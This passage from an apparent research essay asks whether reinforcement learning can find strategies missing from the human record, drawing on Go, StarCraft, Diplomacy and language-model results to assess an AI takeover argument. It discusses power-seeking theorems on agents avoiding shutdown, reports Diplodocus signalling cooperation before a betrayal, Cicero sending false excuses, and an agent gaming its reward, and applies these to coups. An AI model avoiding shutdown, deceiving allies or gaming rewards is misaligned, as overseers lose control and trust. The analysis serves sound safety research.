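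Straka and colleagues tested how much shaping helps, with four training runs for each kind of reward. After 24 hours, the runs with shaping won 75% of their games against the runs without it. After 48 hours they won 65%, and the lead had vanished in two of the four pairs. The final agent trained without shaping, on roughly ten times as much play as these runs. These results fit the weaker reading of (B), on which missing human knowledge only slows learning. But the comparison was too short to show that the advantage disappears altogether.

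### How well the agent plays

The final agent trained for seven days on four GPUs. Straka and colleagues then entered it on the game's public one-against-one ladder for two months. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and finished first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with that period. It also beat the two highest-rated human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, in records that run to September 2026.

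Human players probably also use many of the agent's strategies. But the agent found its strategies without seeing anyone use them, and together they were good enough to beat the best human players. The agent is therefore a counterexample to (B) as a general law.

Some evidence also suggests that training on wins and losses taught the agent to reason about a hidden opponent. Straka and colleagues looked at which parts of the map the network attends to, and found one component that seems to track where the enemy general might be. After the armies had met, but before the general was visible, this component's attention peaked on the correct three-by-three block of cells on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The researchers note that this does not prove that the policy uses the information.

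The word "superhuman" needs some qualification. Human players have half a second per turn, so part of the agent's edge may come from speed and precision, although people usually queue moves in advance. The agent still loses about a quarter of its games against one of the two best humans and about a third against the other. By the time Straka published his walkthrough, others had built on the released code, and the agent had dropped to second on the ladder.

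The network is also not fully independent of human knowledge. People designed the memory it receives, including where it last saw enemy armies and how long ago. They also built a simulator whose rules match the real game exactly, which nobody has for politics. When they replayed 10,000 recorded games in it, every cell matched on every turn.

### The earlier agent that began with human games

An earlier agent for the same game learned from human games. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, started with 347,000 recorded games and kept 16,320 that involved at least one strong player. They trained a network to predict the human moves and then improved it with PPO. According to the walkthrough, imitation alone reached about the top 150 on the ladder, and plain self-play reached the top 100. Reward shaping and a small pool of past versions as opponents brought the agent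 into the top 25, but it won only about 10% of its games against players in the top five.

The new agent beat the old one 22 games to 1, and the one loss came from a connection failure. It is tempting to conclude that the human games held the old agent back. However, this is not a controlled comparison, because almost everything else differed too:

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Imitation of 16,320 human games | Random weights |
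| Training hardware | One GPU for 36 hours, after the imitation stage | Four newer GPUs for seven days |
| Experience in self-play | About 143 million samples | About 260 billion timesteps |
| Reward | Win or loss, plus shaping | Win or loss only |
| Opponents | Three recent versions of itself | Its current self |
| Network | Convolutional | Transformer |

During self-play, the earlier project also froze most of the network and trained only its final layers, because the simulator was slow. A fair test would train the same network on the same amount of play from both starting points. The current evidence shows that human games are unnecessary for superhuman play here, but not that they do any harm. With a small budget, they clearly helped.

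The earlier agent also shows how RL can miss a good strategy. Without shaping, it settled into gathering one large army and attacking, and never took castles. Straka describes this as a local optimum, meaning a way of playing that no small change improves, although a very different way would be better. Experienced players who defended well could beat the agent.

### Why long horizons favour resources and options

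Castles are useful in many plans because army is useful in almost all of them. Many AI safety researchers similarly expect that, outside games, capable agents with very different goals will tend to gather resources and avoid being shut down, because both help with nearly any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this claim for simplified environments.

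A small example contains most of the idea. An agent at a starting point can move left, to a state called "off" that it can never leave, or right, to a hub that leads to either A or B, where it can stay for good:

$$\text{off} \;\leftarrow\; \text{start} \;\rightarrow\; \text{hub} \;\rightarrow\; \{A,\, B\}$$

Suppose the rewards per turn for being in off, A and B are 1, 2 and 3, in some order. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward goes to the state with reward 3. There are six ways to assign the rewards, and off gets the 3 in two of them. Going right is best in the other four, because it leads to more states. If the hub led to a hundred such states instead of two, going right would be best for 100 of the 101 equally likely positions of the top reward.

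The extra options behind the hub matter only if the agent looks far enough ahead to use them. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the next state's reward counts, so the agent compares the reward for off with the reward for the hub. If those rewards are equally likely to be high or low, left and right are equally likely to be best.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could get from there, taken over many possible reward functions. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, then in the long-run case off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw, and the hub has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. For long-run average reward, they prove that if one set of possible long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, then aiming for the larger set is at least as good for most reward functions, under some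 conditions on how the sets overlap. "Most" means at least half of the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states, leaving out ties. Since shutdown is usually a single outcome with no way out, optimal agents tend to avoid it.

The theorem covers only optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states that the agent can observe fully. Generals.io doesn't meet the last condition because of the fog. Counting shuffles also treats every arrangement of rewards as equally relevant, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately. Even in these simple environments, seeking power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one state leads to three possible outcomes and another leads to only two of them. The first has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but two-thirds of the time the best outcome is one that both can reach, and going through the first is then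 a detour.

Later work tries to drop the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that it is enough for a decision procedure to be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its goal can redirect it towards different outcomes. If a procedure can aim at off, A or B equally easily, most of its possible targets still lie to the right. The result covers many procedures that are far from optimal.

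Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that a trained agent may avoid being shut down. If its training never involved the shutdown state or another state, A, then a goal that values the shutdown state most fits the training data just as well as one with the values of those two states swapped. Training therefore gives no reason to expect the first goal over the second, and an agent with the second would avoid shutdown. The argument also requires a high enough discount factor $\gamma$, because an agent visits the shutdown state only once but can collect reward from a state like A repeatedly.

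All of this assumes that a trained system has something like a goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which surveys these results, calls it an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as something to avoid. It also notes that Turner himself has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. The policy gradient formula somewhat supports this view, since reward appears in it only as a weight on changes to the network. The Generals.io agent receives no reward when it plays on the ladder.

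Philosophers have questioned how much the theorems predict. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish a claim strong enough to support the case for existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but points out that in many situations no option clearly offers more power than the others, so the principle predicts little. It says the principle should predict more where an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

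The theorems suggest that an agent trained on many different long tasks will often find it useful to gather resources and keep its options open, and so will practise both. But they are about the best behaviour, which training may not find. Turner and colleagues make a related point with a lottery, where some ticket would win but someone who doesn't know which one has no real power to win. An agent likewise gains little from options it hasn't learned to use. The early Generals.io agent, for example, ignored castles even though the rules let it take them.

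## Games in which systems went beyond the human record

The Generals.io agent beat the best human players, but people may already have known every strategy it used. Go is a better test of whether RL can find something new, because people have refined its standard patterns over thousands of years and know what normal play looks like. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, including an interview with David Silver, who worked on Go programs at Google's DeepMind. He recalls that AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned without human games, worked out the joseki (standard corner sequences) that people play, then dropped some of them for variations that nobody knew. Professionals now study those variations and play them in top competitions.

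An earlier program, AlphaGo, started from human games and still went beyond them. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, it played a shoulder hit on the fifth line, although Go players learn from a young age to use that move only on the third or fourth. Some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Being faster or steadier than people can explain a program's wins, but it can't explain moves that experts took for errors and later adopted.

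### How search improves a policy

AlphaGo Zero learned from search rather than by the policy gradient. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used search to compare possible continuations before each move, and trained the network to match the search's choices.

The network takes a position and produces a probability $P$ for each legal move, along with an estimate $v$, between −1 and 1, of how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. A tree search then runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that is new to the search, and the network evaluates that position. Along the way, the simulation always takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

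$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $N(a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried move $a$, $Q(a)$ is the average evaluation from those simulations, and $c$ is a constant. The second term steers the search towards moves to which the network assigns high probability but that few simulations have tried.

Suppose a player can either capture a stone (move A) or strengthen a weak group (move B). The network gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%, and the search runs only ten simulations, with $c = 1$.

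1. The first simulation tries A, the network's favourite. The position after the capture looks fairly good, at 0.2.
2. The second also tries A but goes one move deeper, to a reply that cuts off the player's other stones. It brings back −0.6, and the average for A falls to −0.2.
3. The formula now gives A about 0.18 and B about 0.28, so the third simulation tries B, which brings back 0.4.
4. If later simulations keep bringing back −0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the search ends with three visits to A and seven to B.

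The player then makes a move based on these visits, so it will probably choose B, and the game goes on to the end. Training lowers the loss

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log P(a)$$

where $z$ is the final result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $\pi(a)$ is the share of visits that went to each move. (The full version adds a small penalty on large weights.) In the example, $\pi$ is 30% for A and 70% for B, so training pushes the network's 80% for A down towards 30%. If the player won, it also raises the estimate $v$ for this position. The next search from here starts with better probabilities and can spend more of its simulations on what happens after B. Searches from earlier positions improve too, because they get a better estimate whenever a line of play reaches this one.

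The second term of the loss is the same as the imitation loss used in pretraining, except that the target is the search's visit counts instead of human text. AlphaGo Zero was therefore learning to imitate the moves it chose when it had time to look ahead. These are usually stronger than the moves the network would pick alone, so the network can improve by imitating them.

Search only works if the system can predict what would follow from a move it hasn't made. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, which it used both to generate positions and to score finished games. Elsewhere, a learned model of the world could replace the rules, but it would have to be accurate, because search looks for the line of play with the best predicted result, and some lines look good only because the model is wrong about them. The system also needs a way to judge the positions it reaches so that it can choose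 between lines.

Search contributed a great deal to AlphaGo Zero's strength. After 40 days of training, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the same network without search had a rating of 3,055. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games. If the scale holds over a gap this large, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. This is a reason for caution about expecting similar strength in fields where nobody can simulate the consequences of a decision, though the Generals.io agent reached the top of its ladder without search.

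### Imitation against RL in Go

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict the moves in a large collection of human games from the KGS Go server. They gave it the same kind of search and the same thinking time as AlphaGo Zero, and compared the two as AlphaGo Zero trained.

The human-trained player was better at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours. After three days, the human-trained network was worse at Go but still predicted professional players' moves more accurately, getting 54.3% right against AlphaGo Zero's 49.0%. AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, yet its favourite move matched the professional's in almost half of all positions, so RL rediscovered much of the human record before going past it.

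The KGS games came from amateurs, so the experiment does not show how well an imitator of professionals would have played. It also does not show that human data is harmful. AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but was first trained on human games, beat top professionals 60–0 online. It then lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11, but it also used hand-designed features, so the loss can't be attributed to the human games alone.

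*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied the method to chess and shogi as well as Go, again starting from random weights.

### StarCraft and the need for a start

In StarCraft II, a video game, players build an economy and command hundreds of units. A player has about $10^{26}$ options at each step, compared with at most 362 in Go, and takes thousands of actions in a ten-minute game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues used a great deal of human data to train AlphaStar for this game in 2019 (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

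Their reason was that exploration is difficult. To discover that aircraft are better, a policy that has learned to fight with ground units would have to construct the right buildings in the right order and then handle the aircraft well. A partial or poor attempt makes its results worse, so RL trains it to stop trying. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the whole sequence.

AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games. During RL, it received a penalty for departing from the imitation policy and, in some games, a reward for following a strategy drawn from the human data. Its opponents came from a league of earlier and current agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. The league partly served to prevent cycles, in which strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so an agent keeps changing without getting better.

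The developers tested AlphaStar on the game's public ladder under an anonymous account. After imitation alone, its average rating was 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. After 44 days in the league, its ratings were between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the three races it played, above 99.8% of ranked players. RL therefore raised AlphaStar far above the level it reached by imitation. But ranking above 99.8% of players doesn't show that it could beat the best, so AlphaStar is weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero that a system can go beyond everything in the human record. Vinyals and colleagues also warn that their test did not measure how AlphaStar would perform against people who could play it repeatedly and study its habits.

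Smaller experiments on one map varied the amount of human data. On a scale where a bot that never acts is rated 0, an agent with all the human data reached 1,540 and one that only imitated reached 936. RL without any human data reached 149, well below the 418 of the easiest bot that comes with the game. Human data clearly mattered here, but mainly as a starting point. The runs were short, so they don't show that RL from scratch would fail with more computation or an easier sequence of tasks.

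OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, learned without human demonstrations. According to Straka and colleagues, it reached superhuman play using PPO, the same kind of policy gradient method as their own agent, in games long enough to make credit assignment hard. However, it trained against past versions of itself as well as the current one, and it relied on detailed reward shaping, so human knowledge still guided its training through the rewards.

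### Hidden information

Programs have also learned to play well with hidden information, even though a plotter has to act without knowing who is loyal and bluffing looks like a very human skill. In the board game Stratego, players can't see the ranks of their opponent's pieces. Straka and colleagues credit recent work by Sokota and others with superhuman play in this game. That work used a policy gradient with a term that keeps the policy from changing too abruptly, without an elaborate league of training opponents.

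An older example is poker, where the program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Noam Brown, one of its developers, recalls that it sometimes bet around $10,000 into a $100 pot. Strong players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad play. The professionals still lost even though the developers gave them a list every evening of all the hands Libratus had held that day. Bets far larger than the pot have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

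Self-play is especially reliable in Go, StarCraft, Stratego and two-player poker because one player's gain is always the other's loss. The same is true of Dota 2 if each team counts as one player. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games have a strategy with a guaranteed average result against any opponent. In a balanced game, this means not losing on average. Some self-play methods provably approach such a strategy. The system doesn't need to know anything about its opponent, which helps explain why programs that had never played a human could beat champions.

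### Diplomacy, where success depends on other people

Seizing power usually requires allies, so a two-player game leaves out much of the problem. Diplomacy includes more of it. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can attack or support another unit's attack, including one by a different player. Since the powers start out about equal, it is hard to get far without help.

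In full Diplomacy, players negotiate before each turn. In no-press or gunboat Diplomacy, they can communicate only through their moves. Researchers usually score a drawn game by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of the squares. If five survivors hold 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres, the leader scores $100/250$, or 40%. Seven equally good players would average one seventh each, about 14.3%.

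Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play from random weights, with no human data. They first tested it on a two-player version, France against Austria. Some of the best human players of this version could practise against DORA as much as they liked before playing 26 official games against it. DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. Self-play therefore worked despite the size of the game, in which a player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of orders.

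Even there, the "superhuman" DORA could be beaten. Bakhtin and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat a fixed copy of it, and the best of them won 90.5% of its games. A human opponent could hardly get that much practice against one fixed copy, but the result shows that a system can beat expert players and still have large weaknesses.

With seven players, DORA did much worse in unfamiliar company. The main comparison was with SearchBot, the agent from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), which imitates human games and then improves its move by looking one turn ahead. SearchBot had ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular Diplomacy website. Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent at the board with six copies of another:

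| Single agent | The six others | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| RL agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| RL agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

A single DORA agent did badly against six copies of SearchBot, but a single SearchBot also did badly against six copies of DORA, so DORA was not simply a weak player. A lone DORA agent did badly even against six from a second run of the same training program. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each run had settled on its own way of cooperating.

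Suppose two allied armies, one to the north and one to the south, both border an enemy centre. To capture it, one must attack while the other supports. If both attack, they get in each other's way, and if both support, nothing happens. The players can't talk, so they need a convention about which army attacks. If 52% of players expect the northern army to attack, following that convention works 52% of the time and following the opposite one works 48% of the time. RL makes the more successful choice more common, so the 52% grows until almost everyone follows the same convention. Another run that happens to start at 48% ends up with the opposite convention. Players from the same run then coordinate almost every time, but players from these two runs almost always fail to coordinate with each other.

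More self-play wouldn't teach an agent which convention its partners follow if another convention is equally good under the rules. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that in games involving cooperation, even unlimited computation would not guarantee that self-play produces a good partner for people. For example, agents that learned to communicate only with one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

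Systems can learn some general principles of dealing with others without human examples. Dharna and colleagues describe experiments with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do best together by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other. Agents that ignored their effect on each other kept betraying. Agents trained to consider how their actions would change what the other agent learned arrived at tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and betrays only after a betrayal. A later method called M-FOS found a form of extortion that human theorists had identified only within the previous fifteen years. This is good evidence for premise (1) outside purely competitive games. But an agent that knows to reward cooperation can't infer from that which of two armies its human ally expects to attack.

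### How Diplodocus stayed close to human play

Starting from human games helped a lot (36.3% in the table), but that agent had to stay close to its starting point. Bakhtin and colleagues got the best results when they kept using the original human-trained policy to propose moves and stopped training early. Without these limits, RL can move a system away from human conventions even if it began with them.

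For their 2022 agent, Diplodocus, they built this restraint into the search. Let $\tau$ be a policy trained to imitate human games and $u$ the score that the agent expects from its policy $\pi$. The search maximizes

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's probabilities are from the human ones, and $\lambda$ sets the price of that distance. Once the calculation has settled, the probability of an action $a$ is proportional to

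$$\tau(a)\, e^{\,Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's expected score. Suppose people in some position attack 90% of the time and retreat 10% of the time, but the retreat is worth 0.1 more on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent retreats about 11% of the time, almost like the humans. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it retreats about 23% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ almost always.

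The human record is therefore a soft constraint in this formula. If people choose a third move in only one position out of a thousand, then with $\lambda = 0.1$ that move must be worth about 0.68 more than the attack before the agent is equally likely to play either. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an advantage of about 0.07 is enough. The formula rules out only moves to which the human policy gives zero probability.

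When Diplodocus predicts what the other players will do, it draws $\lambda$ from a range of values, so that some of the simulated players stick closely to human habits and others mostly pursue their score. When it chooses its own move, it uses a low $\lambda$. The search therefore looks for a good response to roughly human play. Apart from the penalty, training resembles AlphaGo Zero's, in that the system plays against itself, the search improves on the network's moves, and the network learns from the result.

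Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 no-press Diplomacy games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one bot and six humans, all playing anonymously. The two versions had the best average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on a measure similar to chess ratings. Other bots played in some of the 200 games, so each version's record is based on fewer games. Still, this is the most relevant success for the takeover argument so far, since the agent had to get along with six people to beat them.

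### What an expert saw

Meta, which developed Diplodocus, also built Cicero, which uses a similar search method and plays the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, described both agents to Dharna and colleagues. Playing Germany, traditionally a land power, Diplodocus built mostly ships at the start of the game. Ships can't defend Germany's western border, so the plan fails if France attacks. Most French players didn't attack, because they thought a Germany full of ships was no threat. Playing England in another game, Diplodocus abandoned its whole homeland, later took it back, and finished in an extremely strong position.

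Zijlstra also lost to Diplodocus while playing Austria. Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of his home centres, which players often treat as an act of war. It then made several moves that had no tactical use except to signal cooperation. Zijlstra trusted the signals and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack".

Cicero also had to write messages to people. Its developers tied its messages to its plans, so it generally did not lie about them. If it was about to betray someone, every honest message would have given the plan away, so a filter rejected them all and Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised for not seeing the other player's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it picked up this excuse from human games, where players often offer it after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero tried it repeatedly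 on the same person.

The excuse came from imitation, but Cicero chose when to send a message and when to keep quiet based on what would help it win. A system might combine the human record with RL in this way, learning language and some idea of how people will react from human text, and learning how to use them from training on outcomes.

Zijlstra says that, as a result, he now heads for safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia when he is under attack, instead of defending his home centres. This helped him match Diplodocus for a long time in one of the tournaments he played against it. He suspects that copying its German opening would raise his average score, but he doesn't do it because he hates the thought of losing a good game on one gamble. Dharna and colleagues see this as an example of a general difference between RL, which maximizes the average result, and people, who give more weight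 to the worst case.

Some of the success may simply be due to surprise. The German opening works because French players don't expect it to be dangerous, and the tournament's players were anonymous, so they couldn't warn each other about a particular opponent. If the opening were well known, more of them might attack. Zijlstra's account is also one expert's memory of systems he had a connection with, and a few memorable games can't establish how often each tactic worked. But he is well placed to judge whether a strategy was new to strong players, which is what matters for premise (1).

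### What made these games favourable

All these games have fixed rules, so they can be simulated and played very quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, about 19 every second. Holding that many presidential elections, at one every four years, would take almost twenty million years. A system that loses in a simulator can also start again with no lasting consequences, whereas a failed coup may send the plotters to prison and will put everyone else on guard.

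The rules also determine who has won, so a program can score well at Go only by playing well. When a designer has to invent a score, a program can often score well without doing what the designer wanted. In a video game example from Dharna and colleagues, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations because they made it look successful.

Under these conditions, the evidence for premise (1) is about as strong as it could be. RL has produced strategies that were missing from the human record and has beaten the best human players with them, in some games without learning from any human examples. These results don't show whether RL can do the same for language models on long tasks with unclear outcomes. They also don't show whether the skill would carry over from one task to another, because each agent played only the game it had trained for.

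Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a language model to match the results of a search that, like Diplodocus's, stays close to human play. They report that it beat Cicero at no-press Diplomacy with about 1.5% as much training data, though they had to estimate the amount Cicero used from its hardware use. Knowledge from pretraining seems to have greatly reduced the practice the model needed in the game. The model still depended on a simulator and a search to produce its training examples. These results come from games against other programs, so they don't show how well it plays with people.

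A system that has to work with people, as in Diplomacy, needs data on how they behave, which self-play can't provide. Diplodocus needed a large collection of ordinary games in which people followed their usual habits, but it did not need examples of the brilliant strategies that Zijlstra later admired. If the same is true of gaining power, the shortage of well-documented coups matters less than step (A) suggests, because there is a vast amount of text about how officials, soldiers and voters normally act. Most of that text is description, however, whereas the Diplomacy archive recorded every order that every player gave.

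## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or sharpens old ones

AlphaGo Zero and the Generals.io agent started from random weights, whereas a language model starts RL with what it learned from human text. Some researchers think RL then only "sharpens" the model, making good answers more frequent without adding any that it couldn't already produce. If they are right, the written record would still limit a language model's strategic skill, because it would determine which strategies RL can choose from. That would cast doubt on premise (2), that RL works for language models too.

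### Why RL depends on what the model already does

As with the castles in Generals.io, RL can't reinforce a move that the model never tries. The usual training objective also keeps a language model close to where it started. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe an objective that is equivalent to maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

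Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the model's answer, $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before RL, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The best policy under this objective has the same form as the formula that kept Diplodocus close to human play:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ for each problem. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is best when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

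The ideal result of RL is a reweighted version of the starting model. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A right answer that starts with a probability of one in ten thousand rises to 69%, and one that starts at one in a million rises to 2%. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the one-in-a-million answer rises to 99.8%. An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero for any $\beta$.

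Language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero, because the function that produces their probabilities gives only positive values. In practice, though, RL can reinforce an answer only after the model has produced it. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the formula would raise an answer's probability from $10^{-20}$ to 98%. But the model would need about $10^{20}$ attempts to produce that answer once, which would take over 3,000 years at a billion attempts per second.

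Clay and colleagues tested how small a starting probability can be. They trained several models to produce one particular line from a film, giving a reward only if the exact line appeared:

| Model | Produced the line before RL | Produced the line after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing from RL because it never produced the line and so never got a reward. When the researchers first fine-tuned it on the line, it started at 42.8%, and the same RL took it to 100%.

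More informative rewards helped. When the researchers gave partial credit for text that resembled the line, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. They also tried a competition mathematics problem that another model solved 3.92% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised its success rate to 10.2%, while giving partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a good enough reward can teach a model behaviour that it had almost no chance of producing. Their results support a weaker claim, because the model started with a success rate of 3.92%, or about five successes in 128 attempts. When they trained a version of the model to avoid the right answer, so that it started at 0%, partial credit did not restore the answer, although the model learned some of the intermediate steps. The partial credit also came from a known solution, so it reintroduced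 human knowledge into the training.

### What happens when the base model gets many attempts

Researchers often use pass@k to test whether RL has added an ability. This is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If RL only makes a base model's existing answers more frequent, the base model should solve whatever the trained model solves, given enough attempts.

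*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared open base models with RL-trained versions of the same models on tasks including standard mathematics and programming problems. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the hundreds, the base models caught up and often overtook them. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models more efficient at finding solutions that the base models could already produce.

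Training could raise a model's score on a single attempt but leave it worse at high $k$. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one 60% of the time and the other 2% of the time. RL raises the first rate to 99% but lowers the second to zero, perhaps by making the model commit to a single approach. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 31% to about 50%. With 128 attempts, the base model averages 96%, while the trained model stays at 50%.

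Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses at a problem would include the right answer 63% of the time. But Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning behind most of them. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. So luck probably doesn't explain the result.

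Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt, though their reported results go up to only 256 attempts per problem.

They also replaced the reference model from time to time with the current, partly trained one. According to the formula above, each replacement lets the odds grow again from the new starting point. Two full rounds with $\beta$ at 0.1 have the same effect as one round at 0.05, raising the probability of the one-in-a-million answer to 99.8%, compared with 2% after a single round at 0.1. A penalty for moving away from the base model therefore does little to limit how far a model moves if the developer keeps replacing the reference model.

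Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that RL gave a model new skills on a synthetic task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes the task as combining simple functions and reports that, after RL, the model could handle new combinations that the base model couldn't solve. Synthetic tasks are useful here because pretraining covers them thinly. Pretraining covers mathematics and programming best, so RL has the least left to add in those subjects.

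### A task with twenty steps

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. If a base model gets each step right 10% of the time, it completes the task with probability

$$0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$$

If RL raises its success rate per step to 95%, this becomes

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The base model would not succeed even once at any practical value of $k$, while the trained model succeeds about once in three attempts. By the pass@k test, RL has created a new ability. Byrnes, who doubts that ProRL proved its claim, uses this example to argue the opposite, because the base model could already take every step. He doesn't think raising the probability of a step from 10% to 95% should count as finding a new solution path.

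Byrnes is right that the steps came from the base model, but only the trained model can carry out the plan, and that is what matters for takeover. Running the base model many times would not achieve the same result, even if its odds of success were much better than $10^{-20}$. That would require a way to recognise the successful attempt and a chance to start again after each failure, and a failed coup does not allow another 127 attempts.

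Strategic skill may also consist largely of using familiar steps well. The plotters in a coup talk to officers, move troops and broadcast a statement, and histories of coups describe all of these steps. The hard part is choosing whom to approach, in what order, and when to wait. A model that became much better at those choices would be a better strategist even if it used only steps that are already in the histories.

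Small improvements in per-step accuracy make a large difference on long plans. A system that gets 99% of steps right completes a 500-step task 0.7% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right completes it 61% of the time. This assumes that no mistake can be repaired, which is too pessimistic for most coding tasks but closer to the truth for a conspiracy. Someone who measured only single-step accuracy would see a slight improvement and could easily miss that the system had gone from nearly always failing the whole task to usually completing it.

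However, improving familiar steps doesn't help if the plan needs one that the model almost never takes. If the model gets 19 steps right every time but has a one in a billion chance of taking the last, the plan succeeds at most once in a billion attempts. AlphaGo's shoulder hit on the fifth line was much less extreme, since DeepMind put the chance that a human would play it at about one in ten thousand. The program also found it through search, which would be much harder to use in politics.

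The example also leaves out how RL could raise the success rate per step. If the model practices only the full task, it starts with a success rate of $10^{-20}$ and never gets a reward. But if it can practice shorter tasks made of the same steps, it has some successes to reinforce at every stage. At first, it completes two-step tasks 1% of the time. Once it gets half its steps right, it completes five-step tasks 3% of the time. At 80% per step it completes ten-step tasks 11% of the time, and at 90% it completes the full task 12% of the time.

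### Training at the edge of competence

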